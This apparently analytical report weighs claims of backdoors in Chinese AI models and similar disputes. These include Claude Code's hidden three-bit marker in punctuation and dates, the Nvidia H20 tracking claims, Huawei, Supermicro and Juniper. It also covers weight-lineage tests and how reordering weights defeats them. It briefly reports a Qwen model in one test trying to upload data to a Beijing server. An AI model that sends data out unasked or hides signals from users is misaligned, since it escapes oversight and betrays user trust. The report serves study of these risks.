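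A backdoor in open weights would be unusually easy to prove without revealing how anyone had learned of it. The government could publish the trigger and the exact version of the model, and researchers could test it on their own copies the same day, whereas the public has to take most secret intelligence on trust.

An agency might still keep quiet because the trigger is so obscure that publishing it would reveal that someone inside the company had talked. Criminals could also use a published trigger against companies that had not yet replaced the model. Or the agency might want to watch who uses the trigger, or to use it itself. It could deal with some of these problems by warning large users privately first, or by letting outside experts with security clearances examine the evidence and publish how confident they are. A long silence about a claim that would be so simple to demonstrate should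 make people a little more doubtful of it, but it does not show that the government has found nothing.

### The case for warning before proof

Nobody needs proof of a backdoor to have a good reason to avoid a model. Suppose that a company is choosing between a Chinese model and a more expensive alternative. Let *p*₁ be the chance that the Chinese model has a hidden behaviour that will harm the company, *p*₂ the same chance for the alternative, *L* the loss if it happens, and *S* the extra cost of the alternative. The company should pay for the alternative if

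(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *L* > *S*

Suppose a Chinese model raises the chance of a loss by one in 1,000 compared with an alternative that costs $100,000 more. A power company that could lose $500 million should buy the alternative, because doing so reduces its expected loss by $500,000. A restaurant chain that uses the model to take bookings and could lose $50,000 would spend the extra $100,000 to reduce its expected loss by $50. These numbers are invented and the real probabilities are unknown, but the same small suspicion can justify a ban at one organization and be irrelevant at another.

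The chairmen's best argument is that *S* grows with time. The House intelligence committee warned about equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but small and rural phone carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. On this view, waiting for proof is itself costly. DoorDash's answer suggests that waiting costs a lot for models built deep into other systems and little for most others, which would favour early limits on the deeply built-in models.

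CNAS argues that wide use of Chinese models could benefit Beijing "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger." This is also a reason for precaution, and a security officer can act on it without deciding whether Alibaba has done anything wrong.

Both arguments hold with "could". A committee that changes "could" to "does" doesn't strengthen either one. If people later learn that the evidence was weaker than they had been told, they may ignore the next warning, even if it comes with a trigger they can test. Exaggeration also misdirects defenders. A company that thinks the problem is Chinese backdoors may replace Qwen with an American model and still let its agents upload files anywhere.

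### What a responsible warning would state

A responsible warning would name the product and version and specify whether the problem is in the weights, the hosted service or an agent built on the model. It would give the result as a rate with a comparison, and separate what testers observed from what they think caused it. It would also disclose who ran the test and what they sell. The table shows four published claims rewritten this way.

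| Published wording | Wording that the public evidence supports |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek "covertly funnels American user data to the Chinese Communist Party" (House Select Committee on China) | DeepSeek's app stores users' data in China. Chinese law could require the company to hand it over, but no public evidence shows that it has. |
| Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect" (House Homeland Security Committee) | In tests by security companies, some Chinese models wrote less secure code for certain customers. The cause is unknown. No published test has found a planted trigger in a leading Chinese model, and few people have looked. |
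| "Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users" (OECD) | In a contractor's test, three of four Chinese models scored worse when the prompt named the US government, one of them by only 5%. |
| "Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test" (Reuters) | In one recorded test, an Alibaba model tried to upload a harmless placeholder to an Alibaba Cloud address in Beijing. Cohere, a competitor, does not know why. |

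The rewritten versions are longer, and an editor would have to shorten the last two for a headline. The editor could start by leaving out "secretly".

A warning should also tell people what to do and what would change the advice. For example, blocking an agent's connections to unapproved addresses is sensible whichever explanation of the Qwen upload is right. The House committees recommended that the government evaluate Chinese models systematically. The committees could state in advance which results would lead them to withdraw Finding 5.

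## Similar allegations against Claude Code, Nvidia, Huawei and Supermicro

China and the United States have each accused the other's technology companies of building backdoors, and some of those disputes are old enough that their outcomes are known. Some claims were much easier to check than others. Anyone could inspect Claude Code, for example, whereas no one has publicly produced one of the chips that Chinese spies supposedly hid in Supermicro's servers.

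### The hidden marker in Claude Code

Claude Code runs on a developer's own computer and gives Anthropic's models access to its files and command line. On June 30, 2026, Reddit user LegitMichel777 wrote that the program secretly checked whether some users were in China or connected to a Chinese AI lab. The user found the code while trying to restore a disabled remote-control feature, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code after an alleged hidden China-detection backdoor*.

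Other developers could check their own copies, and two soon published matching results. *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) printed the relevant code from version 2.1.196. *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* (Schmalbach, 2026) found that the code was missing from version 2.1.90 but present in 2.1.91, which Anthropic released on April 2.

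Claude Code normally sends its requests straight to Anthropic, but a user can direct them to another server, such as a company's own gateway, a reseller's server or one that runs a different developer's model. The hidden code acted only if the user had done this. It then checked whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi, whether the server's address was on a list of 147 domains, and whether the address contained one of 11 keywords, such as "deepseek" or "moonshot".

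The program then recorded the answers in the punctuation of a sentence that tells the model the date. The address determined the apostrophe in "Today's":

| Server's address | Apostrophe |
|---|---|
| Not on the list, no keyword | Ordinary straight apostrophe |
| On the list only | Curly apostrophe |
| Contains a keyword only | A phonetic symbol that looks like a curly apostrophe |
| On the list and contains a keyword | A phonetic symbol that looks like a straight apostrophe |

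A Chinese time zone changed the date from 2026-06-30 to 2026/06/30. Four apostrophes and two date formats give eight combinations, or three bits of information. Hiding a message this way in innocent-looking text is called steganography. Anthropic had also scrambled the two lists, so a simple text search of the program would not find them.

The marker was only three bits, too few to carry a name or a file, and the only location it could reveal was a time zone covering all of mainland China. But in the code that Thereallo published, the same block of instructions also included the user's email address, if Claude Code had it, so Anthropic could probably have linked a marker to an account.

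The marker went first to whatever server the user had chosen, and reached Anthropic only if that server passed it on. If a user had pointed Claude Code at DeepSeek's models, the marker would have gone to DeepSeek. Schmalbach did not record live traffic, and outsiders have not seen what Anthropic's servers did with the markers.

### From a Reddit post to an official warning

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, confirmed the feature on X almost immediately. He called it "an experiment we launched in March" against unauthorised resellers and distillation, as quoted in The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. He said the team already had better protections, had been meaning to remove the code, and would do so in the next day's release.

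In a June 10 letter to US senators, Anthropic had accused Alibaba of what the experiment was meant to detect. It alleged that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab had used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. Alibaba denied wrongdoing, according to Tom's Hardware.

On July 2, Alibaba told staff that Claude Code carried "back-door risks" and banned its use in the office from July 10. Shen (2026), in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*, quoted the internal notice in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. The notice referred to a "comprehensive evaluation", but Alibaba did not publish one. Alibaba's domains were on Anthropic's hidden list, and the company told employees to switch to its own coding tool, Qoder. It therefore had much the same interest in this allegation as Cohere had in the one about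 Qwen.

China's National Vulnerability Database, which the industry ministry runs, warned on July 8 that versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 could send users' location and "identity-related identifiers" to remote servers without consent, Li and Chen reported for Reuters. It advised people to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade. The first and last versions match what the developers had found, although the developers had examined only a few of the releases in between. Anthropic had been due to remove the code about a week before the warning.

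Anthropic did not dispute how the mechanism worked. It told AFP that the code checked the time zone and whether a request went through a domain tied to an unsupported region or a "known problematic entity" (AFP, *China warns of ‘security backdoor’ in Anthropic AI coding tool*, 2026). Security Magazine's *China Claims “Backdoor” Security Risk in Claude Code, Anthropic Responds* (2026) reports that the company called it an experimental anti-abuse feature. Chow's *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said people in China were never supposed to be using Claude Code.

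That last reply explains why Anthropic wanted to find Chinese users, but not why it hid the check. It also doesn't address users outside China. Anthropic's documentation describes how companies can connect Claude Code to a gateway, and doing so activated the check. The list of domains began with "cn", so a German company whose gateway had a Chinese web address would have received the same mark as a reseller in Shenzhen.

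The Chinese state press exaggerated too. Global Times' *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI* (2026) compared the feature to a repairman who secretly goes through a customer's documents and passes the information to accomplices. The developers who reverse-engineered the program had not reported that the marker code read anyone's documents. The editorial also complained that Western politicians had never produced solid evidence for their warnings about Chinese AI. The complaint is fair for planted triggers but wrong for DeepSeek's app, because South Korean investigators established that the app had sent users' prompts to another Chinese company.

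### Whether "backdoor" is the right word

Security engineers usually reserve "backdoor" for a concealed way around a system's access controls, such as a secret password or a hidden channel for remote commands. Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* examined these possibilities and found no evidence that the marker gave anyone a way into the user's machine. By that definition, the ministry was wrong to call it a backdoor. Claude Code has had flaws that let attackers run commands, but they were unrelated to the marker.

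A looser comparison with backdoors in AI models is less favourable to Anthropic, because the company built the behaviour deliberately, a particular setting triggered it, and ordinary use would not have revealed it. Whether the behaviour was harmful is disputed. A developer who lost an account because of the marker might call it harmful, while Anthropic would say it was enforcing its terms.

Thereallo thought the feature was not "malicious" but was a strange choice for a tool that users have to trust so much. Schmalbach considered the spyware label unproven and preferred "covert route fingerprinting". That is a better name than either side's, because "anti-abuse feature" omits the concealment and "backdoor" suggests control over the user's computer that nobody found.

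Hiding the check probably gained Anthropic little. A serious reseller who discovered it could defeat it by changing the server's name and the computer's time zone, while an ordinary company with an unusual gateway had no reason to try. Anthropic could have blocked unsupported servers openly or documented the check. Its engineers may have feared that resellers would read the documentation, but resellers could also find the check by reading the program.

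### Nvidia's H20 and the plan to track chips

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025 over the H20, an AI chip the company designed for the Chinese market under American export controls. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor" risks and submit supporting documents. The worry was that someone could track the chips or turn them off from abroad, according to *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips* (Tang, 2025).

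The regulator gave two reasons, neither of which was a finding about the H20. According to the English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking features, and that American experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature.

Still, both reasons had some basis. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) links the first to the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan US bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips. On the second, CNAS had argued in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that many chips already contained much of the technology needed to enforce rules about their use. The regulator did not name its experts, so it may have been referring to other work.

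One proposed location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than

*d* = 100 × *t* kilometres

because the signal has to travel both ways. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres, and therefore not in China. A slow answer proves nothing, since the delay could come from the network. The chip also cannot answer at all unless the computer around it has a connection.

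A Chinese data centre could therefore look for tracking by recording all data leaving its servers. A shutdown mechanism would be harder to rule out, because it could be a timer that disables the chip unless it receives a renewal, and there might be no suspicious traffic until the chip stopped working. The H20 belongs to a family of processors with about 80 billion transistors and runs software that Nvidia controls, so its owners can't inspect everything in it.

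Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (quoted in Sun, 2025). By saying "should not", Reber was also answering some people in Washington who wanted Nvidia to build such controls.

The regulator appears never to have published evidence of a backdoor in the H20. But the suspicion that Americans were tracking AI hardware was partly right. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers, either in the packaging or in the servers themselves, to catch smugglers. These devices were separate from Nvidia's chips, so they aren't evidence of a backdoor in the chips. In December, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location-checking software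 that customers could choose to install.

The American proposals made a hidden tracker more plausible but probably less necessary, since Congress was debating a public tracking requirement. They also gave Beijing a security argument for favoring Chinese chips, which it already wanted to do. Tom's Hardware describes Chinese officials in 2026 discouraging purchases of American chips that Washington had approved for sale, as part of that push.

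### Huawei and Britain's source-code inspections

American officials have long alleged that China could use Huawei's telephone network equipment to spy or to cut off communications. Huawei denied this, and in 2010 it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, England, to let inspectors examine its products. Huawei paid for the centre, but its staff had British security clearances and worked under the supervision of British intelligence. They could read Huawei's source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write to create software.

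The inspectors found many problems in Huawei's software. In its 2019 report, the board that oversaw the centre described software for one mobile base station that contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. Some were old enough to have well-known flaws. The inspectors also counted more than 5,000 uses of safe functions for copying memory and more than 600 of unsafe ones. An unsafe copy can overwrite neighbouring data, which may let an attacker take over the machine. Using the unsafe functions also went against Huawei's own rules for its engineers.

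Britain's National Cyber Security Centre attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. This is the best-informed public judgement on Huawei's products, since it came from an intelligence service with years of access to the code and no obvious reason to protect the company. The defects were still a security risk, because anyone who found one, including Chinese spies, could use it to attack a British network.

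The inspectors also had trouble proving that the source code they read matched the finished programs that operators install. Huawei's process for building programs from source code was so complicated that for years the inspectors could not reproduce the finished programs exactly. A company with something to hide could show inspectors clean source code and ship a program built from another version. The centre did not report that Huawei had done this, but it could give only "limited assurance" about the equipment.

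In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that Vodafone had found "hidden backdoors" in Huawei equipment in Italy years earlier. Vodafone replied that the report mostly concerned Telnet, an old service that engineers use to control a device remotely, and that nobody could have reached it from the internet. Huawei had failed to remove it after testing, which was bad practice but is common in other companies' products too.

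The second, more serious story is Bloomberg's December 2021 report that Australian intelligence had traced a 2012 intrusion to a Huawei software update. The update supposedly contained code that recorded communications, sent them to China and deleted itself after a few days. Former officials described the case to Bloomberg, which found no evidence that Huawei's leaders knew about it. Huawei denied the account, and no government has published the code. If the account is true, the code was a real backdoor of a kind that Britain's inspectors never reported. They could easily have missed such code because it came in an update and then deleted itself.

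Governments acted before this was resolved. In August 2018, Australia excluded companies that were likely to receive orders from a foreign government that conflicted with Australian law. It did not name Huawei or claim to have found anything in the company's equipment. In January 2020, Britain decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of the country's 5G networks. Six months later, it ordered operators to remove all of Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027.

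The inspectors had not found a backdoor in the meantime. US sanctions had restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology, so the company would have had to redesign its products around other parts. British officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for the equipment operators would be installing, although the sanctions had not changed the equipment already in use.

### Supermicro and the missing chip

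In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had added chips to motherboards for Supermicro, an American server company, at factories in China. The chips, some no bigger than a grain of rice, supposedly reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg attributed the account to 17 unnamed people.

The described attack targeted the baseboard management controller, a small computer inside a server that lets administrators control it remotely. The controller loads its software from a memory chip when it starts. An implant on the connection between the chip and the controller could change part of this software as it loaded and make the controller accept instructions from an attacker. Since the controller can supervise the whole server, the attacker might then alter the main operating system.

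Apple, Amazon and Supermicro issued unusually detailed denials, and Apple repeated its denial in a letter to Congress. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro hired an outside investigations firm, which tested current motherboards and older types sold to Apple and Amazon, and found no malicious hardware. The firm was working for Supermicro, and because it could test only a sample, its result could not rule out a small number of altered boards.

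Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security specialist, also had doubts. Bloomberg had quoted him by name as an outside expert, not as one of the 17. He said on a podcast that he had explained to the reporters how such implants could work in theory, and was uncomfortable with how closely the published attack resembled his explanation.

Other researchers soon showed that the attack, which some people had thought impossible, was feasible. Trammell Hudson demonstrated a version of it on a Supermicro board in December 2018. In 2019 Monta Elkins hid a chip that cost about $2 inside a Cisco firewall, using about $200 of equipment, as Wired reported. Like the backdoored Qwen models that researchers made in the laboratory, these demonstrations show that such an attack is possible but are not evidence that Chinese spies carried it out.

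Bloomberg stood by its reporting and in February 2021 published another article, which described a longer American investigation of Supermicro. It reported that the Pentagon had found unauthorised code in its Supermicro servers in 2010, and that hackers had reached Intel in 2014 through an update from Supermicro's website. Two named executives described official briefings on added chips. Supermicro called the article a mixture of "disparate and inaccurate allegations".

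The second article did more to broaden the accusation than to prove the original claim. Malicious software in an update is a different attack from a malicious chip on a motherboard, and a much more common one. An executive's memory of a briefing is evidence of what officials believed, but the executive may never have seen a chip. Even 17 sources would provide little more evidence than one if they had all heard about the same investigation.

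Nobody has publicly produced an altered board in the eight years since the first report, which is fairly strong evidence against the story as Bloomberg told it. A laboratory can photograph, X-ray and test an implant. If the chips had reached almost 30 companies, many people would have had a chance to find one, and a researcher who did would have become famous. The lack of a board is weaker evidence against a smaller operation, because companies scrap old servers and the FBI could have collected a handful of altered boards without telling anyone.

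### What investigators need to settle a claim

Outsiders have confirmed some backdoors beyond doubt. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewall software. It released a repaired version, and researchers who compared it with the old one soon found a master password disguised as debugging text. Anybody with an affected firewall could test the password by logging in with it. Nobody has publicly proved who planted it.

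Schmalbach used the same method on Claude Code, comparing version 2.1.90 with 2.1.91. The method works quickly because people can follow a program's instructions and because the investigators had a version without the suspicious code. An open-weight model is harder to check this way because people can't tell what its weights do by reading them, and its first release has no earlier version to compare.

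Alibaba or Moonshot could offer foreign governments the kind of access that Huawei gave Britain, by letting cleared inspectors read the training data. This would help because poisoned examples are much easier to recognise than their effect on the weights. However, they would face a harder version of the problem that inspectors had in Banbury. To show that the data produced the published model, they would have to repeat an enormously expensive training run, and small differences in the calculations might still produce different weights. Examining copies of the model saved at several stages of training would be a cheaper but partial check.

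Huawei's experience also suggests that a company should not expect openness to clear its name. Inspectors who examine any large product closely will find flaws, and a suspicious customer can interpret each one as a possible backdoor. A developer that refuses inspection avoids the embarrassment of having those flaws found, but people may then imagine something worse.

### When the ability to interfere is enough

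The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Americans more often associate with companies like Huawei. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

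The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But in August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

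The majority accepted the argument that a developer can change how its model behaves, and that a military that depends on the model may not notice until the change matters. This is a reasonable basis for choosing a supplier, and it doesn't require a hidden trigger or any past sabotage, just as Australia did not need to find a backdoor before it excluded Huawei.

Every developer can influence its own models, though, so having that ability is not evidence that a developer has used it. A buyer that wants to treat suppliers differently has to compare how likely each is to use it. The Chinese intelligence law is relevant to that comparison, and so is the Claude Code episode, in which an American developer used its control over a regularly updated program to add a check without telling users.

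The court's argument is weaker for self-hosted Chinese weights than for a hosted model from either country. Alibaba cannot access or change a copy of Qwen that an American company has downloaded, though a trigger planted before release would remain in it.

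## What the warnings have done to markets and policy

Governments began restricting Chinese AI in January 2025, within days of DeepSeek's app becoming popular and long before Cohere recorded Qwen's upload attempt. They generally acted without evidence that the supplier had sabotaged anything, as did the court that upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. The governments worried about where users' data went and which government could give the developer orders.

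### Restrictions since January 2025

The table lists ten of the main restrictions. All of them cover DeepSeek, and a few cover other Chinese products too.

| Date | Government | Scope | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | US Navy | Any use by personnel | Security and ethical concerns about the model's origin and use |
| January 30, 2025 | Italy | Processing of Italian users' data | DeepSeek's failure to explain its data practices |
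| January 31, 2025 | Texas | State-issued devices | Harvesting of data |
| January 31, 2025 | Taiwan | Public agencies and critical infrastructure | Leaks and transfers of data to China |
| February 4, 2025 | Australia | Federal government systems and devices | Data collection, and orders a foreign government could give |
| February 6, 2025 | Canada | Federal government devices | Collection and storage of personal information |
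| February 10, 2025 | New York | State devices and networks | Surveillance, censorship and harvesting of data |
| June 2025 | Berlin's data-protection regulator | The app in Apple's and Google's German stores, which the regulator asked them to remove | Unlawful transfers of data to China |
| July 2025 | Czech Republic | Public administration | Chinese law could force DeepSeek to hand over data |
| December 2025 | US Congress, in the annual defence act | Pentagon systems and work by its contractors | The identity of the developer |

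Eight of the ten government measures are based at least partly on concerns about how users' data is handled. The Navy and Congress objected to the model's developer. None of the ten governments cited a planted trigger as its reason.

Concern about data justifies banning the app, but it is a poor reason to ban weights that an agency runs on its own servers. The Czech cybersecurity agency made this distinction in its warning, which exempted DeepSeek's open models if their code was open to inspection and they ran locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers. The same concern can apply to American services. In January 2025, India's finance ministry told its staff to keep AI tools off office devices to protect confidential documents, naming both ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

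The American defence act is broader because it covers DeepSeek's AI no matter how the Pentagon runs it. It also requires the Pentagon to consider excluding AI from other Chinese developers. Data protection alone could not justify such a rule, so the case for it depends on the developer's exposure to Chinese law and its control over training.

A wider federal ban may have followed. A Chinese headline of October 20, 2026 read "US bans government use of DeepSeek, commerce ministry responds." It was listed beside *纳斯达克金龙中国指数收跌2.35%* (2026), a stock-market report in the business daily 每日经济新闻. The headline does not give the ban's scope or the reason for it.

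### Bills in Congress

The No Adversarial AI Act would cover all federal agencies. Members of both parties introduced it in both chambers in June 2025, according to *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech* (Baksh and Friedman, 2025). Under the bill, agencies could not use AI from companies such as DeepSeek unless Congress and the White House budget office approved, MeriTalk reports. The sponsors cited ties to the Chinese Communist Party. The House committees recommended much the same ban in November 2026, which suggests that Congress had not enacted the bill in its original form.

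Another proposal deals with distillation. In April 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga drafted a bill to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models and to consider sanctions against them, according to Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). A company could face sanctions under the bill even if it had never hidden anything in a model.

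In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The bill would be more useful to buyers if the government published reproducible test results rather than another general warning, which would mostly help the Chinese developers' competitors.

### What the House committees recommended

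The joint House report of November 20, 2026 makes 12 recommendations. The House Homeland Security Committee groups them under five aims: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit extraction, and setting lasting rules with allies.

The strictest proposals would keep Chinese-developed models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny adds that the federal ban would have a narrow waiver process. According to Smalley, other proposals would create a standard for recording where models come from, an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, and a programme to evaluate Chinese models systematically.

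These are recommendations from committee chairmen and have no legal force. Congress would have to pass a law, or the administration change its purchasing rules, for them to take effect. CNBC, according to an extract on Slashdot, reported in July that the administration could consider purchasing bans for government agencies and the companies that serve them.

Most of the recommendations would make sense even if no Chinese model contained a backdoor. A hospital that discovers an ordinary flaw in a model needs to know which of its products contain that model, whoever made it. An American open model at a competitive price would give buyers another choice. The proposed ban depends more on suspicion, but the committees' legal and strategic arguments for it don't require a backdoor either. The evaluation programme is the only recommendation that could show whether a model contains one.

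### Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash

The committees opened their inquiry in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. Airbnb had said publicly that it relied on Qwen because the model was "fast and cheap". The chairmen replied that American companies adopting such models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026).

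By July they had spoken with both companies, and their letter to DoorDash was milder. It accepted that businesses might choose Chinese models for their performance, lower cost and flexibility, or to avoid depending on a few American suppliers. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) shows that the letter called for "appropriately tailored safeguards" in sensitive uses. The April letter had implied a much broader demand.

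Airbnb told the committees that one of its customised Qwen models powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, IANS reports.

DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had tried or downloaded models from at least six Chinese developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the company's count of 25 deployed model families includes any family that cost at least $5,000 to run. The 25 families could therefore have cost as little as $125,000 in total, a small sum for a company of DoorDash's size, though the real total could be far higher. The count shows how widely its engineers had tried Chinese models, but not how much of the business depended on them.

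Anysphere, by contrast, sells a product built on a Chinese model. Its Composer 2 is based on Moonshot's Kimi, a fact that became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. A customer that had banned Chinese AI could have been using Composer 2 without knowing that the ban applied.

None of the three is reported to have switched away from Chinese models because of the inquiry. DoorDash said it could replace most of them almost immediately, so its continued use looks like a choice. If Cursor changes its base model, the reason may be hard to determine, because SpaceX agreed to buy the company for $60 billion. SpaceX sells to the US government and owns xAI, which makes its own models, so it would have legal and commercial reasons to drop Kimi.

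### Why a ban by origin is hard to apply

In August 2026, the American network company Cisco published research on model lineage, the chain of earlier models from which a model descends. Townsend (2026) reports in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* that a country-of-origin label can hide a model's dependencies and inherited behaviours. The table shows how far a model's label can differ from its lineage.

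| Model | Published by | Starting weights | What the publisher added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Anysphere, United States | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | More pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| R1 1776 | Perplexity, United States | DeepSeek-R1 | Training to remove censorship |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | DeepSeek, China | Meta's Llama 3.3 | Training on DeepSeek-R1's answers |

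A ban on models published by Chinese companies would cover only the last of these, which started as an American model. A ban on models built from Chinese weights would cover only the first two. To cover all three, a law would also have to ban models trained on a Chinese model's answers. That would include models such as the one CTGT distilled from DeepSeek V4 Flash, even though it did not inherit DeepSeek's censorship. Such a law would also be harder to enforce, because anyone can generate training examples with a Chinese model and delete the record of where they came from.

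Investigators can often identify starting weights if they have both files. Let *W* be a block of weights in the suspect model and *W*₀ the matching block in a possible ancestor. The relative distance between them is

*d* = ‖*W* − *W*₀‖ / ‖*W*₀‖

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Light fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so *d* is close to zero. For two unrelated blocks of the same size and scale, the numbers have almost nothing in common and *d* is about √2, or 1.4. A low *d* across many blocks is therefore strong evidence of shared ancestry.

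Somebody who wants to hide a model's ancestry from this test can reorder the model's internal parts without changing its answers, so that the blocks no longer line up. Heavy retraining also increases the distance. Distillation into a fresh model copies behaviour but not weights, so the test would find nothing. Customers of a closed product such as Cursor cannot run the test because they never receive the model file.

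An AI bill of materials would help with honest suppliers. It could list the base model, its version and checksum, and the sources of any distilled training data. To deal with dishonest suppliers, the government would need the power to inspect the weights and to penalize false declarations. It would also have to decide how far back to trace a model's origins, since developers have published so many derivatives of Qwen alone.

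A model's ancestry is also only a rough guide to its risk. In experiments by Zhan and colleagues, fine-tuning weakened backdoors without removing them. A derivative of Qwen could inherit a planted behaviour in full, in part or not at all. Buyers can use ancestry to decide which model to test, but they still have to test it.

### Alibaba's shares after three allegations

If investors thought an allegation would cost Alibaba many customers, its share price should fall by more than the rest of the market. Economists estimate this with an abnormal return, which in its simplest form is

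abnormal return = change in the company's shares − change in a comparison index

The comparison index removes news that affects every similar company, but it cannot remove other news about Alibaba.

On November 14, 2025, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba helped the Chinese military with operations against American targets. Alibaba denied it. Its American shares closed nearly 4% lower, while the Nasdaq Composite hardly moved. The memo could explain much of the gap, but Hong Kong stocks had already fallen that day after weak Chinese economic data, and Alibaba's American shares may have been catching up. The memo's allegations concerned military support and access to customer data, not a backdoor in Qwen.

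On February 13, 2026, the Pentagon posted a list of alleged Chinese military companies that included Alibaba, then withdrew it the same day. Alibaba's American shares fell after the list appeared, although the allegation did not concern a backdoor. Being on the list limits a company's business with the Pentagon and can deter investors, even if nobody has found anything wrong with its products. That day's closing price is hard to interpret because investors had to react to the listing, the withdrawal and the possibility that the Pentagon would post the list again.

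Cohere's post of October 26, 2026 came closest of the three to claiming a backdoor, although Cohere did not say that anyone had planted one. The photograph with the Reuters story is time-stamped 2:51 p.m. in New York, so investors there probably had about an hour to react before the market closed. The table compares Alibaba with an index of Chinese companies on that day and three others.

| Date and market | Alibaba | Comparison index | Difference (percentage points) |
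|---|---|---|---|
| October 21, New York | −3.89% | Nasdaq Golden Dragon China: −2.35% | −1.54 |
| October 26, New York | +0.61% | Nasdaq Golden Dragon China: +0.63% | −0.02 |
| October 27, Hong Kong | Down, by an unreported amount | Hang Seng Tech: −1.48% | Unknown |
| October 28, Hong Kong | +1.96% | Hang Seng Tech: +1.40% | +0.56 |

The October 26 figures come from 钛媒体's *美股收评*, a Chinese market summary, which also reports a 0.82% gain for the Nasdaq Composite. Alibaba's shares performed almost exactly the same as those of other Chinese companies. An hour is short, but professional investors usually react to important news within minutes.

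Investors had a full trading session in Hong Kong the next day to react. Alibaba fell along with most large technology companies, including the phone maker Xiaomi, which lost 4.6%, according to 中金在线's *港股收评* (2026). The bank HSBC dropped 5.56% after reporting disappointing results, and property companies fell after poor sales figures. But Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, rose 8.9%. A general loss of trust in Chinese models should have hurt Zhipu more than Alibaba, because Zhipu has no large shopping business to offset the damage. On October 28 Alibaba outperformed the technology index, according to figures in 金融界's *港股收评* (2026).

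Alibaba's worst day in the table came before Cohere's post. 东方财富网's *纳斯达克中国金龙指数收跌2.35%* (2026) records falls on the same day of 3.64% for the online retailer JD.com and 5.69% for the carmaker XPeng. Neither company had any connection with Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder, which SecurityWeek reported on October 21, so Alibaba's fall is weak evidence that the test affected its shares.

These figures can rule out a panic over Cohere's report, but not a small effect such as a loss of half a percent. If the daily change in Alibaba's share price typically differs from the index's by 2 percentage points for unrelated reasons, only an effect of about 4 points would stand out clearly on a single day.

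The market effect of the November 20 House report is even harder to assess. A day earlier, Alibaba had announced adjusted earnings per share 26.5% below forecasts, although AI cloud revenue had grown 53%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Alibaba Q2 2027* (2026). Any change in the share price that week would combine the effects of both events. Alibaba also earns nothing directly when Airbnb or DoorDash runs Qwen's free weights, so a warning could reduce Qwen's use without much effect on Alibaba's profits.

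### Whether the warnings slowed adoption

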